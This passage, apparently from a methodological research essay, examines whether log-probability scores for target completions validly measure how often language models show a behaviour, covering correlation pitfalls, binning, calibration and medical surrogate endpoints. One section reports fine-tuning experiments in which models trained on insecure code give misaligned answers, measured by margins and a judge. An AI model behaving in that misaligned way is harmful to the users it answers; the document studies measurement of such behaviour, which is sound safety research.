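| TriviaQA | MMLU, a different test | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
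| TriviaQA | log-likelihood | −0.58 | −0.17 | −0.90 |
| SQuAD | multiple choice, answers from the same article | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| SQuAD | BoolQ, a different test | 0.79 | 0.09 | −0.30 |
| SQuAD | log-likelihood | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| HumanEval | multiple choice, plausible errors | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| HumanEval | log-likelihood | −0.19 | −0.03 | −0.43 |

The log-likelihood version is the closest to a score on a single target completion, and it did badly on three of the four tests. On TriviaQA, the correct answers became less probable during training while the models answered more questions correctly. Hangya and colleagues do not identify the cause. The models may have moved probability from the short reference answers to longer wordings of the same facts.

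On GSM8K, the log-likelihood version worked well only when the target included the reasoning steps. The HumanEval average combines very different results for six programming languages. The within-run coefficient was 0.78 for Python but between −0.28 and −0.43 for the other five.

Multiple-choice scoring, which resembles counting how often a margin is positive, had high within-run correlations on most tests. General improvement could explain much of this, because base models get better at nearly everything as pretraining continues. Substituting a different test hardly lowered the within-run values. MMLU, a set of academic questions, tracked generated TriviaQA answers about as well as TriviaQA's own questions did. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, correlated with SQuAD at 0.79 within runs but at −0.30 when ranking models. A developer could use BoolQ to confirm that a run is progressing, but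 the high within-run value is poor evidence that BoolQ measures the same skill as SQuAD. Correlating step-to-step changes would be a better test, although five to nine checkpoints per run are too few to estimate that correlation well.

The ranking coefficients are also less certain than they look. The published p-value for a Spearman correlation of 0.90 is 0.04, which is what the usual approximation gives for five models; for eight, it would be 0.002. The p-values for 0.80, 0.50 and −0.30 also fit five models. Those for the pooled coefficients fit about 40 checkpoints, the number listed for the five models other than Pythia, whereas the eight models have 55 in total. Hangya and colleagues say the analysis covers eight models and do not explain the difference.

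With only five models, the approximation understates the p-value. Of the 120 possible orderings of five models, ten give a correlation of at least 0.90 in either direction, so the exact two-sided p-value is 0.08. The rankings may also partly reflect how long each model was trained, because a model trained on more data has more late checkpoints in its average. The pooled values can differ so much from the within-run values because they also reflect differences between models.

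Hangya and colleagues also tested whether multiple-choice or log-likelihood scores could predict a checkpoint's generative score. For each checkpoint, they fitted a line to the previous three and applied it to the new multiple-choice or log-likelihood score. With generative scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error for multiple choice was between 0.025 and 0.054. For log-likelihood it was 0.07 on TriviaQA, 0.66 on SQuAD, 1.9 on HumanEval and over 100 on GSM8K, even though the within-run correlation on GSM8K was 0.81. When the three earlier checkpoints have similar log-likelihood scores, the fitted line can be extremely steep, so a small change in the score produces an absurd prediction.

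The low errors with multiple choice also need a baseline for comparison, since performance often changes little from one checkpoint to the next. A natural one would be to carry forward the last generative result. These tests all concern capabilities. Hangya and colleagues left out safety behaviours because they considered the models too small.

### A margin that rises with harmful and harmless data

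Nadaf measured the log-probability margin for misaligned answers at six steps during fine-tuning on insecure code and on the same code with an educational framing, using three seeds for each. The two margin columns below give the average rise in nats from the original model. The misalignment rates in the last column are invented.

| Training step | Insecure code | Educational code | Invented rate |
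|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 37.4 | 34.5 | 4% |
| 50 | 39.0 | 34.4 | 3% |
| 100 | 38.7 | 34.8 | 4% |
| 180 | 39.5 | 35.0 | 3% |
| 300 | 39.5 | 35.3 | 4% |
| 375 | 39.5 | 35.0 | 3% |

About 95% of the rise in the margin with insecure code happened in the first 20 steps. Any correlation across checkpoints would therefore depend heavily on whether it included the original model (step 0). The correlation between the invented rates and the insecure-code margins is 0.92 with step 0 and −0.53 without it. A better schedule would save several checkpoints during the first 20 steps, when most of the change happens.

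Nadaf also tried to predict the movement of the margin before training began. For each prompt $x$, he computed how quickly the first training step would change the margin:

$$R(x) = \langle \nabla m(x),\, u \rangle, \qquad u = -\operatorname{sign}(\nabla \mathcal{L}).$$

Here $\nabla m(x)$ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the model's weights, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the fine-tuning data. A step along $u$ changes every weight by the same amount, up or down, whichever reduces the loss. This closely matches the first step of Adam, the standard training algorithm. A positive $R(x)$ means the step shifts the model towards the misaligned answer.

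At every checkpoint, the correlation between these readings and the later movement of the margin was between 0.77 and 0.80. This correlation was calculated across 75 prompts, and both quantities come from log-probabilities, so it is not a correlation with behaviour across checkpoints. The readings for one dataset also predicted the movement under the other dataset nearly as well. They mostly identify prompts whose margins move easily under any fine-tuning, so they provide no evidence that the model will misbehave on those prompts.

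The judge flagged more answers after educational code (4.5% to 8.0%) than after insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%), although the margin rose more with insecure code. Both rates started at zero, so a researcher with only one of these runs could report a positive correlation between margin and rate, whereas comparing the two runs gives the opposite result.

Nadaf also argues that the margin can register differences when the judged rate is zero, and that comparing two fixed answers to the same prompt cancels the effects of difficulty, topic and length. These are good reasons to use it to study small changes inside a model. But the margin rose 89% as much with educational code as with insecure code, so most of its movement is unrelated to the intent behind the data. He acknowledges that he cannot explain this shared movement and that the margin reflects the judge's and the fine-tuned models' version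 of misalignment, because the answers came from them.

His two four-subject mixtures, one of bad advice and insecure code and the other of harmless data, allow a more direct comparison because the judged effect was large. The judge flagged 26.9% of answers after training on the bad mixture and 1.0% after training on the harmless one. But the summed log-probability of the misaligned answers rose by similar amounts, 128 nats with the bad mixture and 115 with the harmless one. It rose by 112 nats in a model trained on insecure code alone, less than with the harmless mixture. A developer who treated a rise of 100 nats as a warning sign would have raised a false alarm about the harmless model.

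The margin and the judged rate moved in the same direction under one intervention. Nadaf blocked training from changing a set of weight directions shared by several misaligned models. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this lowered the margin by 0.54 nats and the judged rate from 22.6% to 20.9%. With about 700 generations per model, the 1.7-point difference in rates has a standard error of at least 2.2 percentage points, so it could easily be chance. Blocking random directions instead lowered the margin by 0.15 nats, but he did not have that model's generations judged. The result is consistent with a link between the margin and the behaviour, but too weak to confirm one.

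### Overfitting in small code models

In a study by Sirivella and colleagues, a log-probability score worsened substantially late in training while judged quality hardly changed. They trained three small models to write Python code from instructions, with three seeds each, and tested nine checkpoints per run, 81 in all. The models were a two-layer transformer and a recursive model, each with about 28 million parameters, and a 20-layer transformer with 47 million. The recursive model applies the same two layers repeatedly, for an effective depth of 20.

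Each run went through the same 38,119 examples 40 times. The score was the average loss per token on correct code from held-out examples, which is the negative of the length-normalised log-probability. At each checkpoint, the model wrote five answers to each of 50 prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 0 to 10 for syntax, logic and relevance.

The 20-layer model's loss reached its minimum of 1.15 after 20 passes through the data, then rose to 1.45 after 40. The typical probability of a correct token fell from 0.32 to 0.23, which lowers the log-probability of a 100-token answer by 30 nats. The average grade fell only from 3.12 to 3.01. It fell slightly for all three seeds, but three seeds would all change in the same direction by chance one time in four.

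Sirivella and colleagues do not propose a mechanism. The overfitted model may have concentrated probability on particular wordings and given very low probabilities to some tokens in the reference code. That would greatly increase the loss, but the model might still generate code of similar quality, worded differently from the reference. The sampling settings could also have limited the effect on the generated code, since a temperature of 0.8 and a top-k of 40 suppress improbable tokens.

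Because of the late rise in loss, the recursive model had a lower loss than the 20-layer model after 40 passes, but the judge still preferred the 20-layer model's code, as it had since the eighth pass. The recursive model also had the lower loss very early in training, so the models' order by loss changed twice.

The two smaller models can be compared by using one run as a control for the other. The recursive model's advantage in loss over the two-layer model shrank steadily, from about 1.0 to 0.1 nats per token, but its judged quality rose relative to the two-layer model's. The judge slightly preferred the two-layer model after one and two passes, when both wrote almost worthless code, but preferred the recursive model from the fourth pass onwards. At the checkpoints with the lowest validation loss, nearly all from the end of training, the recursive model's grade was 0.36 points higher.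 Correlating the levels would have hidden this divergence, because both models improved on both measures over the whole run. The grades come from an unvalidated judge and concern code quality, so the study provides little evidence about how often a model shows a harmful behaviour.

### Preference tuning

In preference tuning, the training objective itself is often a log-probability margin. Researchers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which people or another model preferred one response, and train the model to favour it. With $m(x)$ the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

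$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m_{\theta}(x) - m_{\text{ref}}(x)\,]\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the model being trained, "ref" is the model before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss rewards an increase in the margin but does not require a positive one. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising the margin from −20 to −5 nats cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.20, although the rejected response is still about 150 times as probable as the preferred one.

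In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), Angelica Chen, Sadhika Malladi and colleagues found that most leading preference-tuned models gave the preferred response the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs from common datasets. They also compared this ranking accuracy with win rate, how often a judge prefers the model's generations to those of a comparison model. The two correlated strongly while the model remained close to its starting point, but not throughout training.

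A margin can rise even while both completions become less probable. Suppose the preferred response falls from −100 to −110 nats and the rejected one from −80 to −115. The margin rises from −20 to 5, but the preferred response is now about 22,000 times less probable than before. The lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair, which determine the win rate. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Zhengyan Shi, Sander Land and colleagues found that higher probabilities for preferred responses and larger margins did not necessarily improve the models' performance, and sometimes went with worse performance.

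A correlation measured early in preference tuning may not hold later. Researchers can calculate it separately for early and late checkpoints, and plot the margin and the win rate against how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their original values. They should also keep sampling generations throughout training, because under DPO the margin usually keeps rising even after the win rate has stopped improving.

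## Pooling, averaging and binning

A study with several models and many prompts has enough data to compute more than one of the correlations described so far. The coefficients can differ even if every measurement is exact, and averaging, binning or discarding data changes them further.

### Within and between models

In this invented example, each cell gives a score in nats and a behaviour rate.

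| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −6, 30% | −5, 40% | −4, 50% | −5, 40% |
| Model B | −4, 15% | −3, 25% | −2, 35% | −3, 25% |
| Model C | −2, 0% | −1, 10% | 0, 20% | −1, 10% |

The correlation is +1 within every model and −1 across the three means. Pooling all nine cells gives −0.50, which describes neither relationship.

The pooled value follows from an identity. Let $s_{im}$ and $r_{im}$ be the score and rate for prompt $i$ and model $m$, with $\bar s_m$ and $\bar r_m$ the averages for a model with $n_m$ prompts, and $\bar s$ and $\bar r$ the averages over all cells. Then

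$$\sum_{m,i}(s_{im}-\bar s)(r_{im}-\bar r) = \sum_{m,i}(s_{im}-\bar s_m)(r_{im}-\bar r_m) + \sum_m n_m(\bar s_m-\bar s)(\bar r_m-\bar r).$$

The first sum on the right is the within-model part and the second is the between-model part. In the example they are 0.6 and −1.8, for a total of −1.2. Dividing by the spread of the scores and rates turns the identity into one for correlations:

$$\rho_{\text{pooled}} = \eta_s\eta_r\,\rho_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-\eta_s^2)(1-\eta_r^2)}\;\rho_{\text{within}},$$

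where $\eta_s^2$ and $\eta_r^2$ are the shares of the variance in scores and rates that lie between models. Here they are 0.80 and 0.69, so the between-model correlation gets a weight of 0.744 and the within-model correlation 0.248, which gives −0.496.

The weights depend on which models and prompts the researcher chose. If the gaps between the three models' averages were half as large, for both scores and rates, the pooled correlation would be +0.14. The correlation would still be +1 within models and −1 between them.

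A pooled correlation near zero can also hide two strong relationships. *Bats, bugs, and babies* (2025), a commentary on a study of infant mortality that used county averages, gives a made-up example with 16 individuals in four groups. The two variables correlate at 0.998 across the group means and at −0.07 across individuals, and the commentary describes them as uncorrelated at the individual level. But within each group the correlation is between −0.87 and −0.98. The pooled correlation is near zero because the strong negative relationship within groups nearly cancels the strong positive one between them.

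When every model answers the same prompts, researchers can split the within-model part again. Some prompts may be risky for all models, and others only for a particular one. Subtracting both the model's average and the prompt's average from each cell isolates the second kind:

$$s_{im} - \bar s_m - \bar s_i + \bar s,$$

where $\bar s_i$ is the average score for prompt $i$, and likewise for the rates. In the table, this leaves zero in every cell. The perfect within-model correlations therefore come entirely from differences between prompts that all three models share, and the score cannot identify a prompt that is unusually risky for one model.

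### Simpson's paradox and ecological correlation

Simpson's paradox, which the statistician Edward Simpson described in 1951, occurs when a relationship reverses after groups are combined. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, argue that it is most likely when researchers use data on one level to draw conclusions about another, such as using differences between people to draw conclusions about individuals. For example, people who respond faster on mental tests also tend to be more accurate, but any one person makes more mistakes when hurrying. The table shows the same situation with models in place of people and prompts in place of occasions.

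The paradox may be fairly common, despite its reputation as a curiosity. Kievit and colleagues cite a simulation in which 1.67% of randomly generated tables with three yes/no variables showed a complete reversal. That figure depends on how the simulation generated the tables, so it is not an estimate of the rate in real studies.

Correlations between group averages are called ecological correlations. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, Robinson (1950) compared them with correlations across individuals, using 1930 United States census data on the 97 million people aged ten and over.

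| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | 48 states | Nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

In Robinson's US data, about 9.9% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of native-born people, yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. The usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. Robinson concluded that ecological correlations, which are computed from group-level figures, cannot substitute for correlations between individuals. An across-model correlation is ecological, so it cannot establish that a score ranks prompts correctly.

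The table also shows that larger groups gave stronger correlations. Robinson attributed this to two opposing effects of merging areas. Merged areas are more mixed, which raises the correlation within them and by itself would lower the ecological correlation. But merging also leaves less of the total variation between areas, which raises the ecological correlation, and he judged this effect considerably more important. Grouping prompts into a few broad topics, or models into a few families, could raise a published coefficient in the same way.

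### A real disagreement in sign

In their study of the length of chains of thought, Kwiatkowski and colleagues averaged the coefficients from separate questions and also pooled the chains from all the questions. They found different signs within and across questions. The coefficients below are for the untrained Llama model. NuminaProof is a set of mathematical proofs.

| Chain length correlated with | Pooled over all chains | Average of per-question coefficients |
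|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct answer, NuminaProof | slightly positive | clearly negative |
| Log-probability of the correct answer, MATH | negative | negative |
| Probability of the correct answer, MATH | slightly negative | slightly positive |

In the first row, the relationships within and between questions probably cancel out. For a given proof, the reference text was less probable after longer chains, but proofs that elicited longer chains on average seem to have had more probable reference texts. The split does not strictly prove this, because the average of the per-question coefficients weights every question equally, whereas the within part of the identity gives more weight to questions whose lengths and log-probabilities vary widely. A few such questions could make the two differ.

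Kwiatkowski and colleagues consider the per-question value more relevant because their training method rewards a chain by comparing it with other chains for the same question. When they trained on log-probability, the chains became much shorter early in training on both datasets. The pooled coefficient on NuminaProof would not have predicted this. When they used raw probability as the reward on MATH, where the per-question coefficient was slightly positive, chain length did not collapse. The study shows that pooled and per-question coefficients can differ, but because it correlates a score with length, it provides no evidence about whether log-probabilities predict behaviour.

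The within-run, pooled and across-model coefficients of Hangya and colleagues can differ for the same reason.

### Averages over many prompts

Averaging can raise a correlation without reversing its direction. Suppose differences between models account for 5% of the variance in scores and 5% in rates. The other 95% is specific to each combination of model and prompt, and is unrelated between scores and rates. If the models' true averages correlate at 0.9, the correlation across models depends on the number of prompts in each average as follows.

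| Prompts averaged per model | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 |

Using more prompts improves the estimate of the relationship between the models' averages, but it does not make the score better at predicting behaviour on a single prompt. Even each model's true average score would explain only 4% of the variance in rates on individual prompts ($0.9^2 \times 0.05$). If those rates had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the prediction errors would still have a standard deviation of 9.8 points.

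This isn't a flaw if the decision concerns averages. A developer choosing which of two models to release may reasonably care about the average rate over typical prompts, but a developer who wants to block dangerous prompts before the model answers them needs the correlation for single prompts, which in this example is almost zero.

### Binning by score

Binning is another form of averaging. The researcher sorts the data by score, divides them into groups of equal size and correlates each group's average score with its share of positive labels. This makes a trend in yes/no labels visible, but it removes most of the scatter that a correlation coefficient is supposed to measure.

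If the correlation between score and label is $\rho$, and each bin contains $m$ generations, the binned coefficient is approximately

$$\rho_{\text{binned}} \approx \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho^2 + (1-\rho^2)/m}}.$$

The formula assumes that the chance of a positive label changes linearly with the score and that each generation comes from a different prompt. With 1,000 labelled generations, it gives these values.

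| Number of bins | True $\rho = 0.1$ | True $\rho = 0.2$ | True $\rho = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No binning | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Grouping generations into ten bins by score raises a correlation of 0.2 to 0.9. If half the labels are positive and the scores follow a bell curve, the share of positive labels rises from about 32% in the lowest bin to 68% in the highest. The trend is real, but the score would rank a randomly chosen positive generation above a randomly chosen negative one only about 61% of the time.

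Binning does not make the evidence for a relationship stronger. A correlation of 0.9 across ten bins has a p-value of about 0.0004, while a correlation of 0.2 across 1,000 generations has a p-value well below one in a billion. With only ten bins, chance alone also produces a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5 about one time in seven when score and label are unrelated.

Binning affects the regression slope much less than the correlation. *A misadventure of the correlation coefficient* (2022) shows this with simulated data scattered widely around a line with a slope of 0.5. Averaging the points over ten intervals greatly increased the correlation but left the slope almost unchanged. The paper accepts binning where the average is what matters, for example when most of the connections on one segment of a nerve cell are active together.

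### The binned coefficients in Zenn and Geiping

Zenn and Geiping's main correlations between probability and correctness across prompts are Pearson coefficients computed over ten bins. They used 500 prompts for five of their six benchmarks and 445 for GPQA, so each bin contained about 50 answers. According to the formula, unbinned correlations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would become 0.58, 0.82 and 0.95 after binning. Binned coefficients near the top of the scale therefore hardly distinguish moderate relationships from strong ones. The nearly perfect coefficient for an 8-billion-parameter base model on MATH500 could correspond to an unbinned correlation of 0.4 or to a much higher one.

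They also computed Spearman coefficients from individual answers. These followed the same pattern across benchmarks and model families, including the negative values for base models on IFEval, but were less extreme than the binned coefficients. Binning therefore made the relationship look stronger without changing its direction.

Part of the gap has another cause, because a Spearman correlation with a yes/no label cannot reach 1. Zenn and Geiping give its upper limit as $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71, but the limit depends on the share $\pi$ of correct answers:

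$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

The correlation between a uniformly distributed score and a binary correctness label can be at most 0.87 when half the answers are correct and 0.52 when 90% are. Binning avoids this limit because the share of correct answers in a bin can take many values. This is a good reason to look at binned data, but the unbinned coefficient and its limit together better show how well the score separates individual correct answers from incorrect ones.

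### Discarding data before the analysis

Removing incoherent generations can reverse a correlation because it changes the denominator of the rate. In this invented example, the score rises from Model A to Model C.

| | Coherent | Misaligned and coherent | Misaligned share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 8% | 8.9% |
| Model B | 70% | 7% | 10.0% |
| Model C | 50% | 6% | 12.0% |

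If the scores are equally spaced, they correlate at −1 with the misaligned share of all generations and at 0.99 with the misaligned share of coherent generations. Fine-tuning could easily produce this pattern if it raised the score and made more answers incoherent. The share of all generations measures how often a user would receive a coherent misaligned answer. The share of coherent generations better measures what the model tends to do when it functions normally, though its coherent answers may come from an unusual set of prompts. Researchers should choose one rate as the primary measure before computing the correlation, and report both.

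Keeping only prompts with at least one positive label, for example to avoid taking the log of zero, sets a minimum on the observed rate for each prompt. With ten generations per prompt, the lowest rate that can remain in the data is 10%, however rare the behaviour really is.

| True rate | Share of prompts kept | Average observed rate among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10.5% |
| 3% | 26% | 11.4% |
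| 10% | 65% | 15.4% |
| 30% | 97% | 30.9% |

The filter shrinks a thirtyfold difference in true rates to a threefold one. With equal numbers of prompts in the four groups and a score equal to the log of the true rate, it lowers the correlation between score and observed rate from 0.71 to 0.57. Some of the drop comes from range restriction, since the filter removes mostly low-scoring prompts. The filter can also raise the correlation, for example if the score varies widely among prompts that never elicit the behaviour. A binomial regression does not need this filter.

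Zenn and Geiping excluded prompts that produced empty responses and compared all models on the same remaining prompts. If each model had kept its own set, differences between models could have come partly from the prompts. With a shared set, however, a single model that often returns empty responses can remove prompts from the analysis of all the others.

### What to report

Researchers who publish a correlation should state its unit (prompts, models or checkpoints) and the number of units. They should give the number of generations when they describe how precisely they measured each rate.

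Studies with several models should report the correlations within and between models separately. The medical study *Longitudinal multi-omics of host–microbe dynamics in prediabetes* does the equivalent for people sampled on repeated visits. It calculates the within-person correlation using repeated-measures correlation, which gives each person a separate baseline but assumes the same slope for everyone. With models in place of people, this amounts to subtracting each model's average score and rate and correlating what remains. The shared slope can hide opposite relationships in different models, so each model's own coefficient is worth reporting too. A result might read: "Across 20 models, the correlation was 0.62 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.83). Within models, it was 0.31 over 200 prompts, and ranged from −0.05 to 0.52."

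A paper that shows binned data should also give the number of bins, the number of observations in each and the unbinned coefficient. Zenn and Geiping plot the individual answers behind the bin averages and print both coefficients, so readers can see how widely the answers scatter around the averages. For each filter, researchers should report how many prompts and generations it removed for each model, and the correlation with and without it.

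## Which design answers which validity question

People use log-probability scores to rank prompts, compare models, monitor training, choose interventions and predict rates. Each use needs its own test, because a score can pass one and fail the others.

| Question | Data points | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Which prompts will this model fail on? | Prompts given to one model | Score and observed rate |
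| Which model is riskier? | Models, ideally from many families | Average score and average rate |
| Has this training run changed the behaviour? | Steps between checkpoints, in several runs | Change in score and change in rate |
| Will an intervention that lowers the score also lower the behaviour? | Interventions, each compared with the unmodified model | Change in score and change in rate |
| How often will the behaviour occur? | Prompts or models held back from fitting | Predicted rate and observed rate |

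### Convergent validity, predictive validity and responsiveness

Ranking one model's prompts requires convergent validity, meaning that a measurement correlates with established measurements of the same thing. Subramonian and colleagues distinguish this from ecological validity, which is whether an artificial test reflects what happens in real use. A score could match labelled generations on template sentences and still have little relation to ordinary conversations. They also point out that some applications use language models to rank existing texts. There, the probabilities directly determine the outcome, so the score isn't a proxy.

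A score used to choose between models needs predictive validity, the ability to predict an outcome that the researcher has not yet measured. A correlation across models with known rates is only indirect evidence of predictive validity. A more direct test is to use the score to predict the rates of a model family left out of the analysis.

Monitoring a training run requires responsiveness. COSMIN, a set of consensus guidelines for assessing health questionnaires, defines this as an instrument's ability to detect change over time in what it measures. The guidelines recommend correlating changes on the instrument with changes on another measure. Angst (2011), in *The new COSMIN guidelines confront traditional concepts of responsiveness*, objects that there is often no gold standard. He prefers to give patients two questionnaires before and after the same treatment and see which registers the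 larger change.

In a reply published with Angst's article, the guidelines' developers argue that an instrument should register the right amount of change. If a treatment has a moderate effect, a questionnaire that shows a large one overstates it. The same applies to log-probability scores. Nadaf's margin rose by tens of nats even after harmless fine-tuning, so a large change is poor evidence of responsiveness. Angst's objection matters less for these scores, because researchers can usually label more generations to get an imperfect but usable comparison.

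### Calibration

No correlation coefficient shows how often a behaviour will occur. If the target completion always accounted for a tenth of the behaviour's total probability, for example, the two probabilities would correlate perfectly, but the completion's probability would understate the behaviour's by a factor of ten.

| | Score (nats) | Probability of the target | Behaviour rate |
|---|---|---|---|
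| Prompt 1 | −6.91 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Prompt 2 | −5.30 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Prompt 3 | −3.91 | 2% | 20% |
| Prompt 4 | −3.22 | 4% | 40% |

The last two columns correlate at exactly 1, and so do their logarithms. But the target's probability would be wrong by a factor of ten on every prompt if used as an estimate of the behaviour rate.

Such an error can matter a great deal at scale. Jones and colleagues define aggregate risk as the chance that at least one of $n$ queries, each answered once, produces the behaviour:

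$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 - r(x_i)\big).$$

If each of 10,000 queries has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful output, the aggregate risk (the chance that at least one does) is 63%. Underestimating the rates by a factor of ten would lower the estimate to 9.5%. Jones and colleagues forecast this risk for one specific harmful output per substance. With 1,000 evaluation queries, their forecasts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 20.

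Labelled generations can supply the missing factor. The researcher fits a line such as $\log r = a + bL$ on some prompts (here $a = 2.30$ and $b = 1$), then uses it to predict rates for other prompts. If the predictions are calibrated, regressing the true log rates on the predicted ones gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. When there are few generations per prompt, the researcher can group prompts by predicted rate and compare each group's average prediction with its observed rate. Grouping inflates a correlation, but it does no harm here because the comparison is between the rates themselves.

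The fitted line may fail for a different model, temperature or set of prompts. If the target made up 1% of the behaviour in a second model, the line would underestimate that model's rates by a factor of ten. Calibration also doesn't guarantee a useful ranking, since predicting the average rate for every prompt is right on average but doesn't separate risky prompts from safe ones.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

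Medical statisticians have studied a similar problem for decades with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that replace the outcome of interest in a clinical trial, usually because they are available sooner. For example, a cancer trial might measure the time until a tumour grows instead of how long patients live. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the heart drugs encainide and flecainide because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, but the drugs turned out to increase the risk of death.

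In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate. The central one is that, once the surrogate is known, knowing which treatment a patient received adds nothing to the prediction of the true outcome. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, replaced this pass-or-fail approach with two separate measures of association. The individual-level one is

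$$R^2_{\text{indiv}} = \frac{\sigma_{ST}^2}{\sigma_{SS}\,\sigma_{TT}},$$

the squared correlation between surrogate $S$ and true outcome $T$ among patients, after removing differences between trials and treatments. The trial-level one, in its simpler form, is

$$R^2_{\text{trial}} = \frac{d_{ab}^2}{d_{aa}\,d_{bb}},$$

where $d_{aa}$ and $d_{bb}$ are the variances across trials of the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the true outcome, and $d_{ab}$ is their covariance. A single trial provides only one pair of effects, so it cannot show how well one predicts the other.

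Buyse and colleagues divided four ovarian cancer trials into 50 units, mostly treatment centres, and found that the time until the disease progressed was a good surrogate for survival, with an individual-level $R^2$ of 0.89 and a trial-level $R^2$ of 0.94. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) shows that the two can differ sharply. Across 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients, those with no detectable invasive cancer left after drug treatment before surgery had a 56% lower hazard of recurrence, progression or death. Yet the trial-level $R^2$ was only 0.03 (95% interval 0 to 0.25), so treatments that eliminated more tumours did not predictably keep more patients free of the disease.

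One explanation is that patients with milder disease do better on both the surrogate and survival, whatever treatment they receive. Prompt difficulty and topic can similarly influence both the scores and the labels, creating a correlation across prompts. A treatment may also affect survival without acting through the surrogate, for example through toxicity. Doctors may treat patients more aggressively after a poor surrogate result, which weakens the surrogate's link with survival. Similarly, if a developer responds to a high score with more safety training, the score may no longer match the final model's behaviour.

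### From clinical trials to language models

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this theory to products built on language models. Each change to the product, such as a new system prompt, takes the place of a clinical trial. The surrogate is an "eval", a test of the system's outputs that usually relies on a judge. The true outcome comes from an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or the new version.

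Schultzberg uses two constructed examples to prove that individual-level and trial-level validity are independent. In the first, every change raises the eval score by 1 or 2 points, and the score fully accounts for the change's effect on users. But higher scores help users under half the changes and harm them under the other half, so the gain in score does not predict whether users benefit. In the second, each change raises the score and the outcome by the same amount, although the two are unrelated among users of the same version. By the same reasoning, the strength of the correlation across prompts does not show whether a log-probability score can be used to judge interventions.

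Noise weakens the trial-level relationship, as it does the correlations described earlier. With reliabilities of 0.8 for the eval effects and 0.5 for the user effects, a true $R^2$ of 0.6 appears as 0.24. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known sampling variances. Even with a true $R^2$ as high as 0.6, only about 20% of proposed changes can be decided from the eval alone in his main example, which allows at most a 10% risk of a wrong decision. The rest still need an A/B test.

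Schultzberg's one application to real data found almost no relationship. He compared pairs of headlines from 183 experiments by the news site Upworthy, using GPT-4o mini to rate how clearly each headline described what readers would get. After correction for noise, differences in these ratings explained 2.3% of the variance in the effects on clicks. Both measurements were fairly reliable, so noise doesn't explain the weak relationship. But Schultzberg acknowledges that a clear headline may well attract fewer clicks than a teasing one, so this is weak evidence against evals designed for the outcome of interest.

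He also analyses judge errors. In his setting they affect the surrogate, whereas with log-probability scores they affect the behaviour labels, but the algebra is the same. If the judge is equally accurate before and after an intervention, the judged change in the rate is the true change $\tau$ multiplied by Youden's $J$, and a constant $J$ again leaves the correlation unchanged. If $J$ varies between interventions, independently of their effects, the judged relationship becomes

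$$\tilde R^2 = \frac{R^2}{1 + \dfrac{\operatorname{Var}(J)}{\bar J^{\,2}}\cdot\dfrac{\mathbb{E}[\tau^2]}{\operatorname{Var}(\tau)}}.$$

Suppose $J$ averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the interventions lower the behaviour rate by 10 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A true $R^2$ of 0.6 then falls to 0.46.

A judge whose accuracy changes with the intervention can reverse the sign of the measured effect. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a real improvement of 2 points appears as a decline of 0.25 points because the judge is 3 points less sensitive on the new version's outputs. For uncommon behaviours, as in comparisons between models, a change in specificity distorts the measured effect more than a change in sensitivity does.

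### Where the analogy holds

In some ways, log-probability scores suit the medical framework better than Schultzberg's evals do. His evals score outputs while his A/B tests measure users, so the two share no unit for an individual-level correlation. A log-probability score and a behaviour rate can both be computed for the same prompt. Researchers can also give every prompt to both the original and the modified model, whereas most trial patients receive only one of the treatments.

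However, sharing prompts can correlate the errors in the two estimates. If the prompts are a sample from a larger set, an unusual selection can shift the average change in score and in rate together. Schultzberg's correction for noise assumes these errors are uncorrelated. In his simulations, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the average estimate of $R^2$ to 0.86 when the true value was 0.60. Researchers can avoid this by using one random half of the prompts for the scores and the other half for the generations, though this makes the estimates somewhat less precise.

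A medical surrogate ideally lies on the causal path from treatment to outcome. A target completion contributes directly to the behaviour rate, but its contribution may be negligible. If a paragraph has a log-probability of −100 nats, training the model never to write it would lower the rate by about $10^{-44}$. The score can therefore predict an intervention's effect only if the intervention also changes the probabilities of other texts that show the behaviour. Broad changes to the training data might do this, but training directly against the target might not.

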